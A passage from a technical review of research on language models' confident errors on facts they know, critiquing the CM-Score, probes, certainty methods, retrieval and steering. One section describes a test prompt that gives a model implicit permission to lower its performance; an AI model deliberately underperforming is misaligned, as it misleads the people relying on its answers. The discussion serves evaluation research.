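The rise from 16% to 47% is weaker evidence than it looks, because about four in five commitment failures are like the Adam Levine example, where the wrong answer starts the same way as the right one. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had learned that the answer was Adam Smith. The last column is more convincing because it counts cases where the model gave substantial probability to the right answer and then started a different one. The number of these cases hardly changes from the 3-billion-parameter model upwards, but they become a larger share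 of the remaining errors, as do the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted, whose number is also nearly constant.

When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose from 0.33 in the smallest tuned Llama to 0.49 in the largest, and from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models. It stayed at about 0.30 in base models of all sizes. These results support the finding that instruction tuning makes wrong answers more confident, and suggest that the effect is stronger in larger models. They don't replicate the three checks, because Yeom and colleagues didn't test whether a model could answer the same question correctly under another prompt.

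### How stable the knowledge test is

The procedure depends on the first check. If a small change to that check would have moved a question out of the "known" group, the later error may show only that the model never reliably knew the fact.

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) examined six methods for deciding whether a model knows an answer, including a threshold on token probability, a probe, and asking the model whether it needed more information. The study applied each method to multiple-choice questions, then made changes that should not affect what the model knows, such as adding spaces or typos, shuffling the options, or putting one simple worked example first.

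The stability score compares a method's classifications before and after the change. It is the harmonic mean of two overlaps, one for the questions classed as known and one for those classed as unknown, so a score of 1 means identical classifications. For Mistral-7B on the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, the token-probability method scored 0.67 after typos and 0.40 after shuffling. The method that asks the model whether it needs more information scored 0.04 after a worked example was added, probably because the model copied the reply "No" from the example. Different methods also contradicted each other, and in the worst case two of them agreed on only 7% of the questions with the same model and prompt.

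Simhi and colleagues checked their test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with eight settings. On average, two settings put a question in the same group (always right, never right or in between) 92% to 94% of the time. Without worked examples, agreement with the other settings dropped to about 80%.

The two sets of results are closer than they look because they use different scores. Zhao and colleagues also report plain agreement, which was 86% after typos and 75% after shuffling for the token-probability method. Plain agreement is a lenient measure, since two unrelated classifications with the group sizes that Llama had on TriviaQA would agree on about 53% of questions by chance.

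The average agreement of 92% to 94% is also weak evidence about the effect of the prompt, because six of the eight settings used the same prompt and varied only the temperature, the number of samples or the maximum answer length. Another setting replaced the three worked examples with a different three, which made little difference, and the last removed them. The averages imply that agreement was about 97% among the seven settings with examples, so removing the examples reduced agreement by far the most. None of the settings reworded the question or added an instruction, which are the kinds of change the second check relies on.

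A disagreement of 20% is large compared with the effect under study, since changed prompts led to errors on only 4% to 6% of known TriviaQA facts. Some of the disagreement probably comes from formatting, because a base model that sees no examples may answer in a full sentence, and the script accepts only an exact match within five tokens. Even so, many facts that count as known with three examples would not count as known with none.

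The multiple-choice results don't refute the six-answer test. None of the six methods requires the model to produce the right answer repeatedly in its own words, which is much harder to do by luck than picking one of four options. The token-probability method, for instance, can class a question as known before and after a change even if the model picks a different option. After shuffling, Mistral gave the same answer to only 66% of the questions that the method classed as known both times. The steering results also give the six-answer test some support, because steering should help only when a model has learned the fact.

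The results are more directly relevant to the third check, because both groups of researchers fit their thresholds by minimising misclassifications. Zhao and colleagues found that some fitted thresholds were as low as 0.01, which accepts almost every answer, and others were as high as 0.98, which rejects almost all of them. Replacing the extreme values with 0.5 made one method's classifications much more stable. *HACK* uses equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which should prevent some of these extremes, because a large majority of right answers pulls the threshold down.

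A stricter first check could require right answers under several prompts, which would be stronger evidence that the model knows the fact. But it can't require right answers under every possible prompt, because then errors on known facts could not exist. Some prompts have to establish what the model knows and others have to test it, and the choice between them is partly arbitrary. An error that recurs under many ordinary prompts is more worrying for users, but it also weakens the claim that the model knows the answer, because the evidence for that claim may then come only from a single prompt format with three worked examples.

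### Right answers marked as errors

Exact matching causes more trouble in the second check than in the first. Suppose a model knows 1,000 facts and, under a new prompt, answers 960 correctly and 40 incorrectly. If the script rejects 2% of the correct answers because of their wording, it marks about 19 of them wrong in addition to the 40 real errors, so about a third of the apparent errors are correct answers. The model is likely to be certain of these answers, so they would tend to be counted as confident errors.

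In their study of confident errors, Simhi and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer within its first ten tokens, then filtered the remaining errors. They removed answers that contained a synonym of the reference, differed from it by only a letter or two, or shared more than half of its word stems. They also removed replies that began with "The answer is not". The filters discarded between 10% and 45% of the candidate errors. The researchers call this very harsh and say they preferred losing real errors to keeping false ones.

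That was a sensible choice, but the filters mainly catch different wordings of one answer and miss a second answer that is also right. Two of the six examples of confident errors in the first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* have this problem. When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, Gemma-Instruct first named June Lockhart, who was in the 1960s series, and then Molly Parker, who was in the 2018 remake. When asked what measures the number of different species in an area, Gemma changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness", the more precise term. Both changes counted as confident errors.

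Six illustrations are too few to estimate a rate. The manual check found one marking mistake in 40 answers, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 13%. The check also covered answers classed as hallucinations in general, and marking mistakes are probably more common among errors on known facts, where the model has already shown that it can give the right answer.

### How harmless the prompts are

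These errors are surprising only if the prompts give the model no reason to answer badly. Most of the prompts meet this condition. The "realistic" collection has 56 prompts in seven groups. Four groups each contain a single request for help, such as "Please help me with the next questions!". A fifth contains instructions to be clear and factual, and a sixth contains 50 paraphrases of those instructions.

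The seventh prompt is harder to defend. It describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a very hard test. Alice is smarter, half marks are enough to pass, and guessing is better than leaving a blank. Alice asks the questions and Bob, who only needs to pass, tries his best. The prompt also contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Simhi and colleagues themselves describe it as implicit permission for the model to lower its performance, so a model that plays Bob and gets an answer wrong is arguably following the prompt.

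The effect of this prompt depends on the model. According to the counts in the first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Gemma-Instruct made 54% more errors on known facts in Natural Questions under the Alice-Bob prompt than under the child's request for help, and Llama-Instruct made 37% more. The base version of Mistral made slightly fewer. Instruction-tuned models may be more likely to act out the scenario. Dropping the Alice-Bob prompt would lower the totals, but some errors would remain because prompts that demand accuracy also lead to them.

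To check that the prompts seemed neutral, the researchers asked four graduate students to rate them on a scale from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). Each student rated 36 combinations of prompt and question. The average was 2.56 for the help-seeking prompts and 3.60 for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. Prompts that assign the model an ordinary role, such as news reporter, averaged 2.33, which was not significantly different from the average for the help-seeking prompts.

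This is modest support, because it is easy to be more neutral than a jailbreak, and 2.56 lies between "mostly neutral" and "slightly non-neutral". Individually, only two of the five help-seeking prompts were significantly more neutral than the jailbreaks, although each had few ratings. Similar requests for help do appear in public collections of real chatbot conversations. Still, Simhi and colleagues name their reliance on induced errors as a main limitation, since errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

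### Confident errors born of ignorance

If the model never learned the answer to a question, or learned a false one, it fails the first check and the procedure drops the question, however confident the model is. Simhi and colleagues designed the procedure this way to separate errors that contradict a model's knowledge from errors that reflect it, and left the second kind to future work.

The exclusion covers some of the most persistent errors. In tests by Ganesh and colleagues, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks over Claudette Colvin. A model that gives the same false answer under every prompt can't pass a check that requires six right answers, so most prompt-agnostic errors fall outside the set of confident errors on known facts. Because the CM-Score uses only this set, a method could score perfectly without correcting any of the errors outside it.

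Failing the first check does not prove ignorance either. Simhi and colleagues point to research showing that a model can encode a fact and still fail to produce it every time. Some of the errors they class as ignorance may therefore involve facts the model knows but would not produce in six attempts or with any of their prompts.

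## The CM-Score and the ranking of mitigation methods under it

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues define the CM-Score as the share of a model's confident errors on known facts that a mitigation method removes. An earlier form, the CHOKE-Score, appeared in the August 2025 revision of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*.

### Strict and flexible forms

For a single certainty measure d, the score is

CM-d = |M ∩ C_d| / |C_d|

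Here C_d is the set of confident errors on known facts according to measure d, and M is the set of errors that the method mitigated. The vertical bars stand for the number of errors in a set. A method that mitigates none of the confident errors scores 0, and one that mitigates all of them scores 1.

First-token probability, the gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy flag somewhat different sets of errors. The strict form of the score, CM, counts only errors that all three measures flag, while the flexible form, CM-F, counts every error that at least one flags.

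In the 1,000-question example, suppose that all three measures flag 20 of the 60 confident errors and that only one or two measures flag each of the other 40. Method A withheld 6 of the 60. If only one of those 6 is among the 20, its flexible score is 6/60 = 0.10 and its strict score is 1/20 = 0.05. Method B withheld all 60, so it scores 1 on both.

In real data, too, the strict set can be much smaller than the flexible one. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, semantic entropy flagged 20% of the errors on known facts and the gap measure flagged 42%. The strict set therefore contains at most 20% of these errors and the flexible set at least 42%, so the strict set has less than half as many.

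The strict form gives better evidence that the model was confident. First-token probability could flag an error like "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith" as confident, because both names start with the same token. If the sampled answers were split between the two names, semantic entropy probably would not flag it, and the error would count only in the flexible form.

But small sets give imprecise scores. If a method removes 1 error out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true removal rate is 0.1% to 25%. For 6 out of 60, the interval is 4% to 21%. We couldn't conclude from these numbers alone that method A does worse on the strict set than on the flexible one.

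### Right answers kept

A system that withholds every answer gets a perfect CM-Score, because M then contains every error. A system that withholds a random tenth of its answers removes a tenth of the confident errors on average, so it scores 0.10 even if it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

| | Right answers kept | All errors removed | Flexible score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
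| Method A | 95% | 69% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Method B | 95% | 69% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random tenth withheld | 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Everything withheld | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Withholding answers at random removes right answers and confident errors at the same rate, so the share of right answers a method loses is a natural baseline for its CM-Score. Method A loses 5% of the right answers and has a strict score of 0.05, so it does no better than chance on the 20 most clearly confident errors. It removes 69% of all errors only because it is good at finding the other errors.

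Simhi and colleagues report three accuracy figures next to the score, for right answers, for errors and for both together. The figure for errors includes the confident errors. Method A removes 69% of all errors but 83% of the less certain ones (200 of 240), so comparing 69% with its CM-Score of 0.10 understates how differently the method treats confident and less certain errors.

The fraction also doesn't distinguish between correcting an error and withholding the answer. One method might correct 30 of the 60 confident errors and another might withhold the same 30. Both would score 0.5, although only the first gives users 30 more right answers. New errors don't affect the fraction either. A prompt that corrected 30 confident errors but turned 50 right answers into wrong ones would still score 0.5, and the new errors would show up only in the accuracy on right answers.

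The CM-Score also doesn't measure how many confident errors remain. A method that scores 0.9 on a model with 600 confident errors leaves 60, while one that scores 0.1 on a model with 60 leaves 54. The score is suitable for comparing methods on one model, but not for judging which of two models is safer to use.

Mistakes in marking lower the best score a careful method can achieve. If 6 of the 60 answers the script marked wrong are actually right, a perfect detector would keep those 6 and score 0.90, while a method that withheld every answer would still score 1.

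### Where consistency comes in

Researchers use consistency to decide which errors to count, but the fraction itself doesn't measure it. The model must first give the right answer in all six attempts, and semantic entropy then measures how far its samples agree on the wrong answer. If the researchers use only first-token probability, they don't consider agreement among the wrong answers.

Appearing under one altered prompt is also enough for an error to be included in the set. The set can therefore contain both errors that only one prompt would produce and errors that recur under every prompt, and each counts once.

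This makes the CM-Score different from the prompt multiplicity measures. Suppose a method changes a model that always answers "Arctic fox" into one that names a different wrong animal under each prompt. The question would move from prompt-agnostic errors to randomness, but the method would get no credit under the CM-Score because every answer is still false.

### The methods tested

*HACK* compares six methods. Two withhold answers on the basis of certainty, two use special prompts and two use probes.

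The first certainty method, called sampling, counts how many different answers a model gives to the same prompt. The printed formula is

1 − |U| / |S|

where S is the set of samples and U is the set of different answers among them. If ten samples are identical, the value is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If all ten differ, it is 0. Simhi and colleagues describe this as an uncertainty score, but it rises with agreement, so it actually measures certainty.

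The mislabelling probably affects only the description, not the results. If the software had also used the score the wrong way round, the system would have withheld the answers that the model repeated most, including many of the confident errors, and the CM-Score would have been high. Instead, the certainty methods had good overall accuracy and much lower CM-Scores. The first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* makes a similar mistake when it says that a method mitigates an answer when uncertainty is *below* the threshold.

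Sampling is a crude measure even when used correctly, because its formula ignores how often each answer occurs. If a model gives one answer nine times and another once, the value is 0.8, the same as if it gives each answer five times.

Predictive entropy, the second certainty method, uses the probabilities of the sampled answers:

PE = −(1/L) Σ ln p(l_i | x)

Here L is the number of samples and p(l_i | x) is the probability of the i-th sampled answer to prompt x. If every sample is "Indian Ocean" and that wording has a probability of 0.9, the predictive entropy is 0.11. Unlike semantic entropy, the formula doesn't group answers by meaning. If the model splits the same 0.9 equally between "Indian Ocean" and "The Indian Ocean", each sample has a probability of 0.45 and the predictive entropy rises to 0.80. The model would then look less certain than if it had contradicted itself. For example,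 the predictive entropy is only 0.72 when seven samples name the Indian Ocean with a probability of 0.6 and three name the Pacific with a probability of 0.3.

Both certainty methods used samples of at most ten tokens. The software drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 and one at 0.1, which nearly always gives the model's most likely answer.

The first prompting method, the self-reflect prompt, has the model assess its own answer so that the system can abstain if the model rejects it. The second, null-shot prompting, tells the model to use information from an "Examples" section that doesn't exist. Its inventors found that this could improve performance on some tasks, though inviting a model to imagine a missing section is an odd way to reduce hallucination. Both methods depend on the model following instructions, so Simhi and colleagues tried them only on the three instruction-tuned models.

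The ordinary probe, a logistic regression on activations from the fifteenth layer, computes

P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b so that the output is close to 1 for wrong answers and close to 0 for right ones.

The tuned probe is the same kind of classifier, but Simhi and colleagues oversampled confident errors on known facts until these made up 65% of its training data. They expected this to raise the CM-Score with little effect on overall accuracy. They used a random half of the data to train any method that needed training.

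### How the methods ranked

The first comparison, in the February 2025 version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, covered only certainty methods. Simhi and colleagues tested sampling, predictive entropy and first-token probability on six models. They used TriviaQA with a prompt written as a child's request for help, and Natural Questions with the Alice-Bob prompt. All three methods missed a notable share of the errors, and sampling did worst. A stricter cut-off would have caught more errors but withheld more correct answers.

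The sampling formula may well rank last because it is coarse. A model that gives the same answer ten times gets a value of 0.9 whether that answer has a probability of 0.95 or 0.999. Predictive entropy distinguishes these cases, so it is more likely to separate a wrong answer from a slightly more certain right one.

That version offered no remedy. The version published in November 2025 added a probe-based method. Simhi and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods on these errors. They also found that existing methods did worse on these errors than on hallucinations in general.

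*HACK* gives the fullest ranking. On Natural Questions, averaged over models and prompts, the results were as follows:

| Methods | Rank by CM-Score | Performance on the ordinary accuracy figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned probe | 1 | Similar to its CM-Score |
| Ordinary probe | 2 | Slightly above its CM-Score |
| Certainty methods | 3 | High overall and on errors in general |
| Prompting methods | 4 | Good on some figures, with the largest drop to the CM-Score |

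The paper shows the scores in charts without printing the values, so the methods' ranking is clearer than the size of most gaps between them. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could reasonably choose a certainty method, but both probes do better on the CM-Score.

On TriviaQA, the tuned probe again had the highest CM-Score, and the certainty methods again scored lower on confident errors than on accuracy.

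Simhi and colleagues report that the tuned probe outperforms existing methods by 1% to 5%, and they describe the gains as slight. If these are percentage points, the tuned probe would catch one to three more of the 60 confident errors in the example, and at most one more of the 20 in the strict set.

Such small differences are hard to measure on sets of this size. Under one prompt, Mistral-7B made 691 errors on known facts in TriviaQA. Semantic entropy flags about 11% of Mistral's errors on that dataset, so the strict set would have had at most about 77 examples. With half used for training, no more than about 39 would be left for the test, and each one would change the score by 2.6 percentage points. Averaging over six models and many prompts makes the result steadier, but less so than if the tests were independent, because the same questions appear under several prompts.

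The prompting methods may also rank low because their average covers only instruction-tuned models, while the averages for the other methods also cover base models. Suppose a certainty method removes 50% of confident errors in every base model and 30% in every tuned one, for an average of 40%. A prompt that removes 35% in every tuned model would rank lower, even though it does better on every model tested with both methods. Since instruction tuning makes wrong answers more confident, such a difference between base and tuned models is quite plausible.

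On the other hand, the null-shot prompt had an advantage over the abstention methods. The test consists of questions that the model answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another, so almost any new wording should correct some of them. The study's altered prompts produced sets of errors on known facts with a Jaccard similarity of 30% to 50%. If two such sets are equally large, 33% to 54% of the errors under one prompt are absent under the other. To find out whether null-shot prompting does more than this, researchers would need to compare it with an irrelevant change of wording.

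The methods also withheld different numbers of answers, and a method that abstains more will tend to have a higher CM-Score. A certainty threshold, a probe and a self-reflect prompt each involve a different tradeoff between catching errors and keeping right answers. Comparing scores would be fairer if every method were first adjusted to keep the same share of right answers, say 95%. This would work for the two certainty methods and the two probes, but not for a fixed prompt that only produces a yes or a no.

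### Grading certainty methods on confident errors

A certainty method withholds answers with low certainty, but the CM-Score is computed on errors that researchers selected for high certainty, so the method's low score is partly a result of that selection.

A system scores exactly 0 on CM-d if it uses the same measure and threshold that the researchers used to select the errors. Every error in C_d lies above that threshold, so the system withholds none of them.

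The flexible score can be above 0. If first-token probability flags only 40 of the 60 confident errors in the example, a system with a threshold on that measure will withhold the other 20 and get a flexible score of 0.33, while its strict score will still be 0.

The February test was circular for one of its three methods. It used first-token probability both to select confident errors and to mitigate them, and set the thresholds for both by the same procedure. The errors this method failed to mitigate are by definition the ones counted as confident, so its result shows how common confident errors are but not how well the method works.

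*HACK* avoids exact circularity because sampling and predictive entropy are not among the three measures that select the errors. But both are closely related to semantic entropy and use samples drawn with the same settings. If all the samples agree on a wrong answer, semantic entropy is close to 0, the sampling formula gives its highest value, and predictive entropy is usually low too.

Simhi and colleagues accept that certainty-based methods should be expected to struggle with confident errors, but argue that these methods consistently miss a distinct type of hallucination, whichever measure or threshold a developer picks. This argument is more convincing for instruction-tuned models than for base models, because in instruction-tuned models the same confident errors recur across prompts much more than the least certain ones do.

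Another, more practical reply is that someone who acts on a false answer is no better off because the failure was predictable. A developer who wants to know which errors will get past a certainty threshold can learn this from a test made up of such errors, and the CM-Score shows how much of the problem remains after adding another method.

The ranking shows that probes catch some errors that certainty methods miss, but because of how the errors were selected, it does not show that probes are better in general. If researchers instead collected the errors that a probe rated most likely to be correct, the probe would score 0 and the certainty methods would look good in comparison.

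The objection has less force against the other results. Neither the prompts nor the probes withhold answers by thresholding one of the selection measures, so the gap between those two families isn't built in to the same extent, and neither is the gap between the ordinary and the tuned probe. Some connection to the selection measures may remain, since a model asked to reflect on its answer is probably more likely to approve it when the token probabilities are high. Tan and colleagues also found that asking a model whether its answer was true worked less well on errors it repeated in every sample.

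A better test would include right answers selected for equally high certainty. The example model gives 540 right answers at a certainty of 0.9, alongside the 60 confident errors. If a method withheld 30 of those errors (50%) and 27 of those right answers (5%), certainty couldn't explain the difference, because it is the same for both groups.

### Training a probe on the errors that count

The tuned probe has the opposite advantage, because most of its training data consists of the kind of error the CM-Score measures. Certainty methods learn little more than a threshold from examples, and prompting methods learn nothing from them.

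Training on the relevant errors is legitimate as long as the test uses other examples, which is the purpose of the random split. A developer who wanted to catch confident errors on known facts would sensibly train on them too. The fairest comparison is with the ordinary probe, which has the same form and is trained on the same layer of the same model. Compared with that probe, the special training data seems to help only a little.

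Even this small benefit may come partly from abstaining more often. Suppose that the ordinary probe's training data has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and that confident errors make up 65% of the tuned probe's training data, leaving at most 35% for right answers. A logistic regression trained on data with more errors assigns higher probabilities of error. If nothing else changed, an answer with a 40% chance of error under the ordinary probe would have a 55% chance under the tuned probe, so the system would now withhold it. Lowering the ordinary probe's cut-off from 50% to 35% would have the same effect without retraining.

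This depends on what the 65% refers to. If confident errors make up 65% of the errors only, and the balance between right and wrong answers stays the same, the cut-off doesn't shift in this way. In either case, comparing the two probes when both keep the same share of right answers would show whether the tuned one is better at recognising confident errors.

A probe may also learn features specific to one prompt or dataset. Simhi and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between kinds of prompt, though for errors on known facts in general, not just confident ones. They collected up to 1,000 errors and 1,000 right answers for each kind of prompt and set aside 30% of them for testing. They trained linear classifiers on the remaining examples from one kind of prompt, such as instructions to be truthful, and tested them on another, such as questions in the voice of a character. For Llama-3.1-8B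 on TriviaQA, these classifiers performed within 5% of ones trained on the target prompt. Results were similar for the other models and on Natural Questions.

This is good evidence that the probes don't just recognise the wording of a prompt. It is weaker evidence that they work on new questions, because the same question can appear under several prompts, so some test questions may also have been in the training data.

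Probes seem harder to transfer to other material. A probe trained on a general collection of hallucinations detected a model's errors less well than one trained on data built for that model, and Chauhan's probe fell to about chance when moved from trivia to unanswerable questions. A developer relying on a tuned probe would probably have to collect new errors and train a new probe for each model. Generating all the datasets and results for the models in *HACK* took two to four weeks on one GPU.

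### Newer and larger models

The ranking is based on six models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Yeom and colleagues counted commitment failures in larger and newer models, which suggests that the CM-Score would still have something to measure there, but their counts can't replace the score.

The two definitions partly exclude each other. In a commitment failure, the tokens that could begin the right answer have a total probability of at least 0.2, so any other first token has a probability of at most 0.8. One published example of CHOKE, an answer from Mistral-Instruct whose first token had a probability of 0.99, could qualify as a commitment failure only if it began with the same token as the right answer. These counts therefore exclude most of the errors that a model makes with the greatest certainty.

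It is also unclear whether the methods would keep the same order. Larger instruction-tuned models gave their wrong first tokens higher probabilities, which should make certainty methods less effective. It is harder to predict whether probes would keep their lead, because confident errors might also resemble right answers more closely in the activations.

Outside researchers could apply only part of the test to commercial models. They can ask each question six times, alter the prompt, and estimate semantic entropy from the sampled answers alone, which is enough to compute a CM-d score for sampling or for a prompt. Training a probe requires the model's activations, which usually only the developer can access, so outsiders couldn't check whether the two highest-ranked methods still rank highest on these models.

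## Retrieval, steering and combined models judged by consistency

Retrieval, steering and combining several models can replace a repeated wrong answer with the right one, which is more useful to the person asking, while certainty thresholds and probes can only withhold it. But unlike abstention, these methods can also produce a new answer that depends on how the question is worded, or make right answers wrong.

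### Retrieval and stable errors

Ganesh and colleagues tested retrieval on Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER, which both draw on Wikipedia. For each question, they searched Wikipedia with BM25, a ranking formula that favours documents containing the query's words, especially rare ones, and added the result to the prompt. They used an automatic paraphraser to produce ten wordings of each question, then compared the proportions of stable right answers, stable errors and randomness with and without retrieval.

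Many answers became reliably correct, but many stable errors turned into unstable answers, and a smaller number of unstable answers turned into stable errors. The paper shows these changes in a diagram without giving the numbers, so it is hard to weigh the new instability against the gain.

One Wiki-FACTOR passage mentions a bar owner named Tarracino. Without retrieval, Llama3-8B-Instruct mostly chose a continuation in which Tarracino retired in 1992, though the correct year is 1989. With retrieval, the retriever found a document containing the right year for some paraphrases, and the model corrected its answer. It didn't find that document for other paraphrases, and the answer stayed wrong, so prompt self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

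In another case, about a boxer named Lyggett who trained for the Croatian national team, the model had mostly chosen the right continuation before retrieval. The passage gave so little context that its paraphrases retrieved very different documents, some of them unrelated, and the model sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.49. Both questions moved into randomness, although retrieval helped on the first and hurt on the second.

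Accuracy can't show how much of this is happening. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions, and its unstable answers are right half the time:

| | Stable right answers | Stable errors | Unstable answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Retrieval system A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65% |
| Retrieval system B | 50 | 20 | 30 | 65% |

Both systems raise accuracy by 15 percentage points. System A leaves more errors that appear under every wording of a question, so a user can't discover them by rephrasing it. System B halves the number of these errors, but the answers to 30 questions now depend on the wording.

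### Where the instability comes from

To test whether retrieval causes the instability, Ganesh and colleagues applied ambiguity to the retrieved documents. They counted the questions for which at least one change of wording brought back a different document. The ranges across their models were:

| | Stable right answers | Stable errors | Unstable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-FACTOR | 24–29% | 42–46% | 69–75% |
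| FEVER | 80–92% | 85–91% | 88–95% |

The link is strong on Wiki-FACTOR and weak on FEVER, where the documents changed for most questions in every class. For two of the 16 models, Bloom-3B and OPT-13B, the documents changed slightly less often for unstable answers than for stable ones. Even the Wiki-FACTOR figures don't prove that the change in documents caused the change in answers, because a vague passage could both scatter the search results and make the model's answers unstable.

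A better test is to hold the documents fixed. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and five paraphrases per question. In one run, each paraphrase retrieved its own five documents. In the other, all the paraphrases used the documents retrieved for the original question. A larger language model judged whether each pair of answers agreed. Document overlap in the table is the Jaccard similarity of the retrieved sets, and 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require combining several facts:

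| | Document overlap | Agreement, own documents | Agreement, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 53.2% | 68.2% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

An overlap of 32.5% means that two paraphrases typically shared only two or three of their five documents. The system compared numerical representations of meaning instead of matching words, so low overlap isn't limited to word-matching retrievers such as BM25. Holding the documents fixed removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. The rest must come from the language model's sensitivity to wording.

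Accuracy again barely reflected the inconsistency between answers. On TriviaQA, it was 56% for the original questions and 55% for the paraphrases, although more than a fifth of the answer pairs disagreed.

The Natural Questions results, broken down by document overlap, support the causal reading. Giving paraphrases the same documents raised agreement from 41.5% to 67.0% when they had originally shared less than 20% of their documents, but only from 64.9% to 69.2% when they had shared more than half.

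The same study found that some automatic paraphrases changed the question when the paraphrasing model couldn't see the reference answer. For example, a question about a person's nationality became one about their ethnic background. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 37.0% to 27.4% with paraphrases written without the answer, but only to 36.4% with those written with it. Ganesh and colleagues used automatic paraphrases without checking their meaning, so theirs probably have the same problem.

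### Retrieval compared with no retrieval

Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, compared how consistent Llama-3.1-8B and QwQ-32B were with and without documents on six datasets, a comparison missing from the fixed-document test and its breakdown. They rewrote each question in six ways, including a casual version, a command and one with spelling mistakes. They measured the spread of the answers as one minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs, so 0 means no spread.

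Retrieving documents for every question increased the spread in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama, the spread rose from 0.268 to 0.327 on TriviaQA and from 0.373 to 0.621 on Natural Questions, but fell slightly on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The Natural Questions figures may be unreliable, because one of the other methods tested on that dataset has a similarity of exactly 1.000 under four of the six rewrites, including misspellings, which looks like a data error.

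The study is mainly about adaptive retrieval, in which the system decides for each question whether to search. One such method searches when token probabilities and attention weights suggest that the model is unsure. With this method, the spread was lower than without retrieval in 9 of the 12 combinations, so retrieval doesn't have to make answers less consistent.

But a system that searches only when the model is unsure never checks confident wrong answers against a document. Jang and colleagues count the cases in which the model would be wrong without documents and the system doesn't search. These made up as much as 9.4% of cases when the questions were misspelled. The count doesn't separate errors on facts the model otherwise knows from errors on facts it never learned.

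In up to 55% of cases, at least one of two human rewrites of a question changed the decision to search. Accuracy also fell sharply, unlike in the fixed-document study. For QwQ-32B with a method that writes its own search queries, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA dropped from 63.4% to 50.6% when the questions contained spelling mistakes. In one case, a rewritten question about the film *Harvest: 3,000 Years* led the model to search for a Korean director, and the search missed the relevant documents. Some human rewrites may also be harder to answer, since the instructions allowed annotators to leave out information.

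*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) also reports that slight changes to the question could greatly affect the performance of 12 systems built from four retrievers and three language models.

### Training a model to agree with itself

One remedy is to train the language model to give the same answer to every paraphrase, whatever the retriever finds. The fixed-document study trained a model with rewards for sharing words with its answers to other paraphrases and for overlapping with the reference answer. On TriviaQA, agreement among Llama's answers rose from 77.8% to 91.3%, and accuracy rose from 56% to 77%.

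Rewarding agreement alone is riskier. With this reward, the agreement of a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, rose from 73% to 79%, but the share of answers containing the reference answer rose only from 58% to 59%. Some of the added agreement is probably on wrong answers. The researchers warn that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative than an inconsistent one.

### Steering toward answers the model already has

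Steering needs no outside documents. Simhi and colleagues changed the activations with this formula:

E′ = E + α · (F − H)

Here E is a list of activations for the current question, F is the average for right answers, H is the average for wrong ones, and α sets the strength of the change. They applied the formula with α = 5 to the 48 attention heads whose activations best distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another.

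They ran the experiment separately for errors on known facts and for errors on facts the model didn't seem to know, computing H from the relevant kind of error each time. They drew up to 1,000 examples of each kind, set aside a fifth for testing and averaged over three random splits. The shares of errors corrected, with ranges over four kinds of prompt, were:

| | TriviaQA: known facts | Unknown facts | Natural Questions: known facts | Unknown facts |
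|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 18–21% | 5–7% | 7–13% | 4–7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13–17% | 5–7% | 11–19% | 2–5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14–19% | 6–7% | 13–23% | 4–6% |

Steering worked better on the questions that Simhi and colleagues' knowledge test had classed as known. They take this as support for the test, because steering adds no facts.

The gap shows that the two groups differ, but this is partly because of how they were chosen. As with null-shot prompting, almost any disturbance might bring back some answers that the model had already got right under another prompt. The experiment had no control that added a random list of numbers of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on the direction of the change.

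When the researchers steered with errors on known facts, between 1% and 5% of right answers became wrong on TriviaQA, and between 1% and 7% on Natural Questions. Correction rates reached 23%, but right answers are far more common than errors on known facts, so even a small loss rate can offset many of the corrections.

Of 1,000 TriviaQA facts that Llama knows, it gets about 53 wrong and 947 right when the prompt asks for truthful answers. Steering corrects 16.8% of the errors, about 9 answers, but turns 4.5% of the right answers, about 43, into errors. Using it on every question would therefore add about 34 errors. The same calculation gives a net increase in errors in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The exception is Mistral on Natural Questions with the truthful prompts.

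These were the gentlest settings. In preliminary tests on Natural Questions, steering a different part of Llama corrected 32% of the errors on known facts but spoiled 15% of the right answers. Changing the main stream of activations that runs through all the layers left no right answers. Steering only when a probe predicts an error might work better, but the study did not test this.

The results cover all errors on known facts, so they don't show how well steering works on the confident ones. Suppose a fifth of the errors are confident and steering corrects 17% of all errors. The corrected errors could all be uncertain, for a CM-Score of 0, or all confident, for a score of 0.85. The researchers also didn't check whether a steered answer stays right when the prompt changes again.

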